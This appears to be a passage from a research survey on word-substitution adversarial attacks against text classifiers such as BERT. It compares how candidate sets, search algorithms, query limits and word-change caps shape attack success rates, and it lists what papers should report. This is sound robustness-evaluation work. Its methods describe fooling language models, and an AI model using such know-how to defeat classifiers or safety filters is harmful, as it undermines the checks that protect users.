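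With HowNet candidates against an LSTM on MR, the grouping raised success by two to three points over the same search without it. Widening the beam from one to eight added another six points. Both improvements are real, but loosening a filter could easily produce a larger one.

Jin and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced TextFooler's importance ranking with a random order. BERT's accuracy on AG News after the attack rose from 12.5% to 80.8%, so the success rate fell from 86.7% to 14.2%. This drop is almost as large as the effect of the strict filters on MR.

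However, they also held the share of words changed at 22%, the average for the normal attack. This limit greatly lowers the success rate of a random order, which uses many of its swaps on unimportant words. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, and with HowNet candidates on Yelp a random order still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for ranking by deletion. It did so by changing more words. On reviews that every algorithm attacked successfully, it changed 7.5% of the words, while ranking by deletion changed 5.1%. How much the algorithm matters therefore depends partly on how many words the attacker may change, and that limit is part of the search space.

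Sometimes most of a gain comes from the algorithm, even when the candidate sets differ. The improved genetic attack has much longer candidate lists than the original. Its success rate on MR was 26 points higher than the original's when each attack used its own search space, and still 17 and 21 points higher in the two shared spaces.

Even here, the candidate set's contribution is hard to separate from the algorithm's. The improved attack may replace the same word more than once, which Zhan and colleagues count as part of the algorithm. But if the second replacement comes from the new word's candidates, the attack can reach words that were not on the original word's list.

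Query limits complicate these comparisons further. To save time, Zhan and colleagues ran the genetic and particle-swarm searches with a population of 10 for 10 rounds, instead of the usual 60 for 20, a twelfth of the normal effort. The genetic attacks' low success rates in the high-success space may therefore be a poor measure of what those algorithms can do. Particle swarm search had the same restriction and still came first, but it used about 14,800 queries per success, compared with 314 for TextFooler.

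### What a comparable report must state

To separate the algorithm's share of a gain from the search space's, researchers introducing a new attack have to run the old algorithm in the new search space, and preferably also the new algorithm in the old one. Without at least one of these runs, they cannot credit the gain to the algorithm. Yoo and colleagues note that the papers introducing PWWS (Ren and colleagues) and the PSO attack (Zang and colleagues) did compare algorithms in the same search space, but only a few.

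Other researchers also need enough detail to rebuild the search space and interpret the rate:

| What to state | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of candidates, and version of the code | TextAttack cut its default for BERT-Attack from 48 candidates to 8 |
| Neighbourhood size ($k$) | Going from 10 to 50 raised success by 19% in relative terms |
| Each threshold, its measure and the text used for comparison | A sentence threshold of "0.5" can mean 28.6°, 60° or 90° |
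| Tagger, and any exceptions to the part-of-speech rule | TextFooler's code lets nouns and verbs replace each other |
| Stop-word list | NLTK's list leaves "never" open to replacement |
| Limits on the number of words changed and on repeated changes | A limit on changed words made random order look far worse |
| Victim model, its accuracy and the number of texts | Copies of BERT can differ in robustness |
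| Denominator | 81.4% of correctly classified texts is 77.4% of all texts in the benchmark |
| Query limit and average number of queries | Genetic search gained four points for 42 times the queries |
| Share of valid examples, as judged by people | Looser limits on the vectors raised success on SST-2 but made more of the labels wrong |

A researcher can recover some missing details from the code, as TextAttack's programmers did for TextFooler's word threshold, but someone has to read the texts to determine what share of the examples are valid.

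Zhan and colleagues complain that earlier papers describe their search spaces in too little detail, compare attacks across different spaces, and leave out results on efficiency or text quality. Two papers from 2025 provide some of this information. *MSCR* gives the limits for each of its sources, and Belde and colleagues report the share of words changed and test a second source separately. Two papers are too few to show whether reporting has improved across the field.
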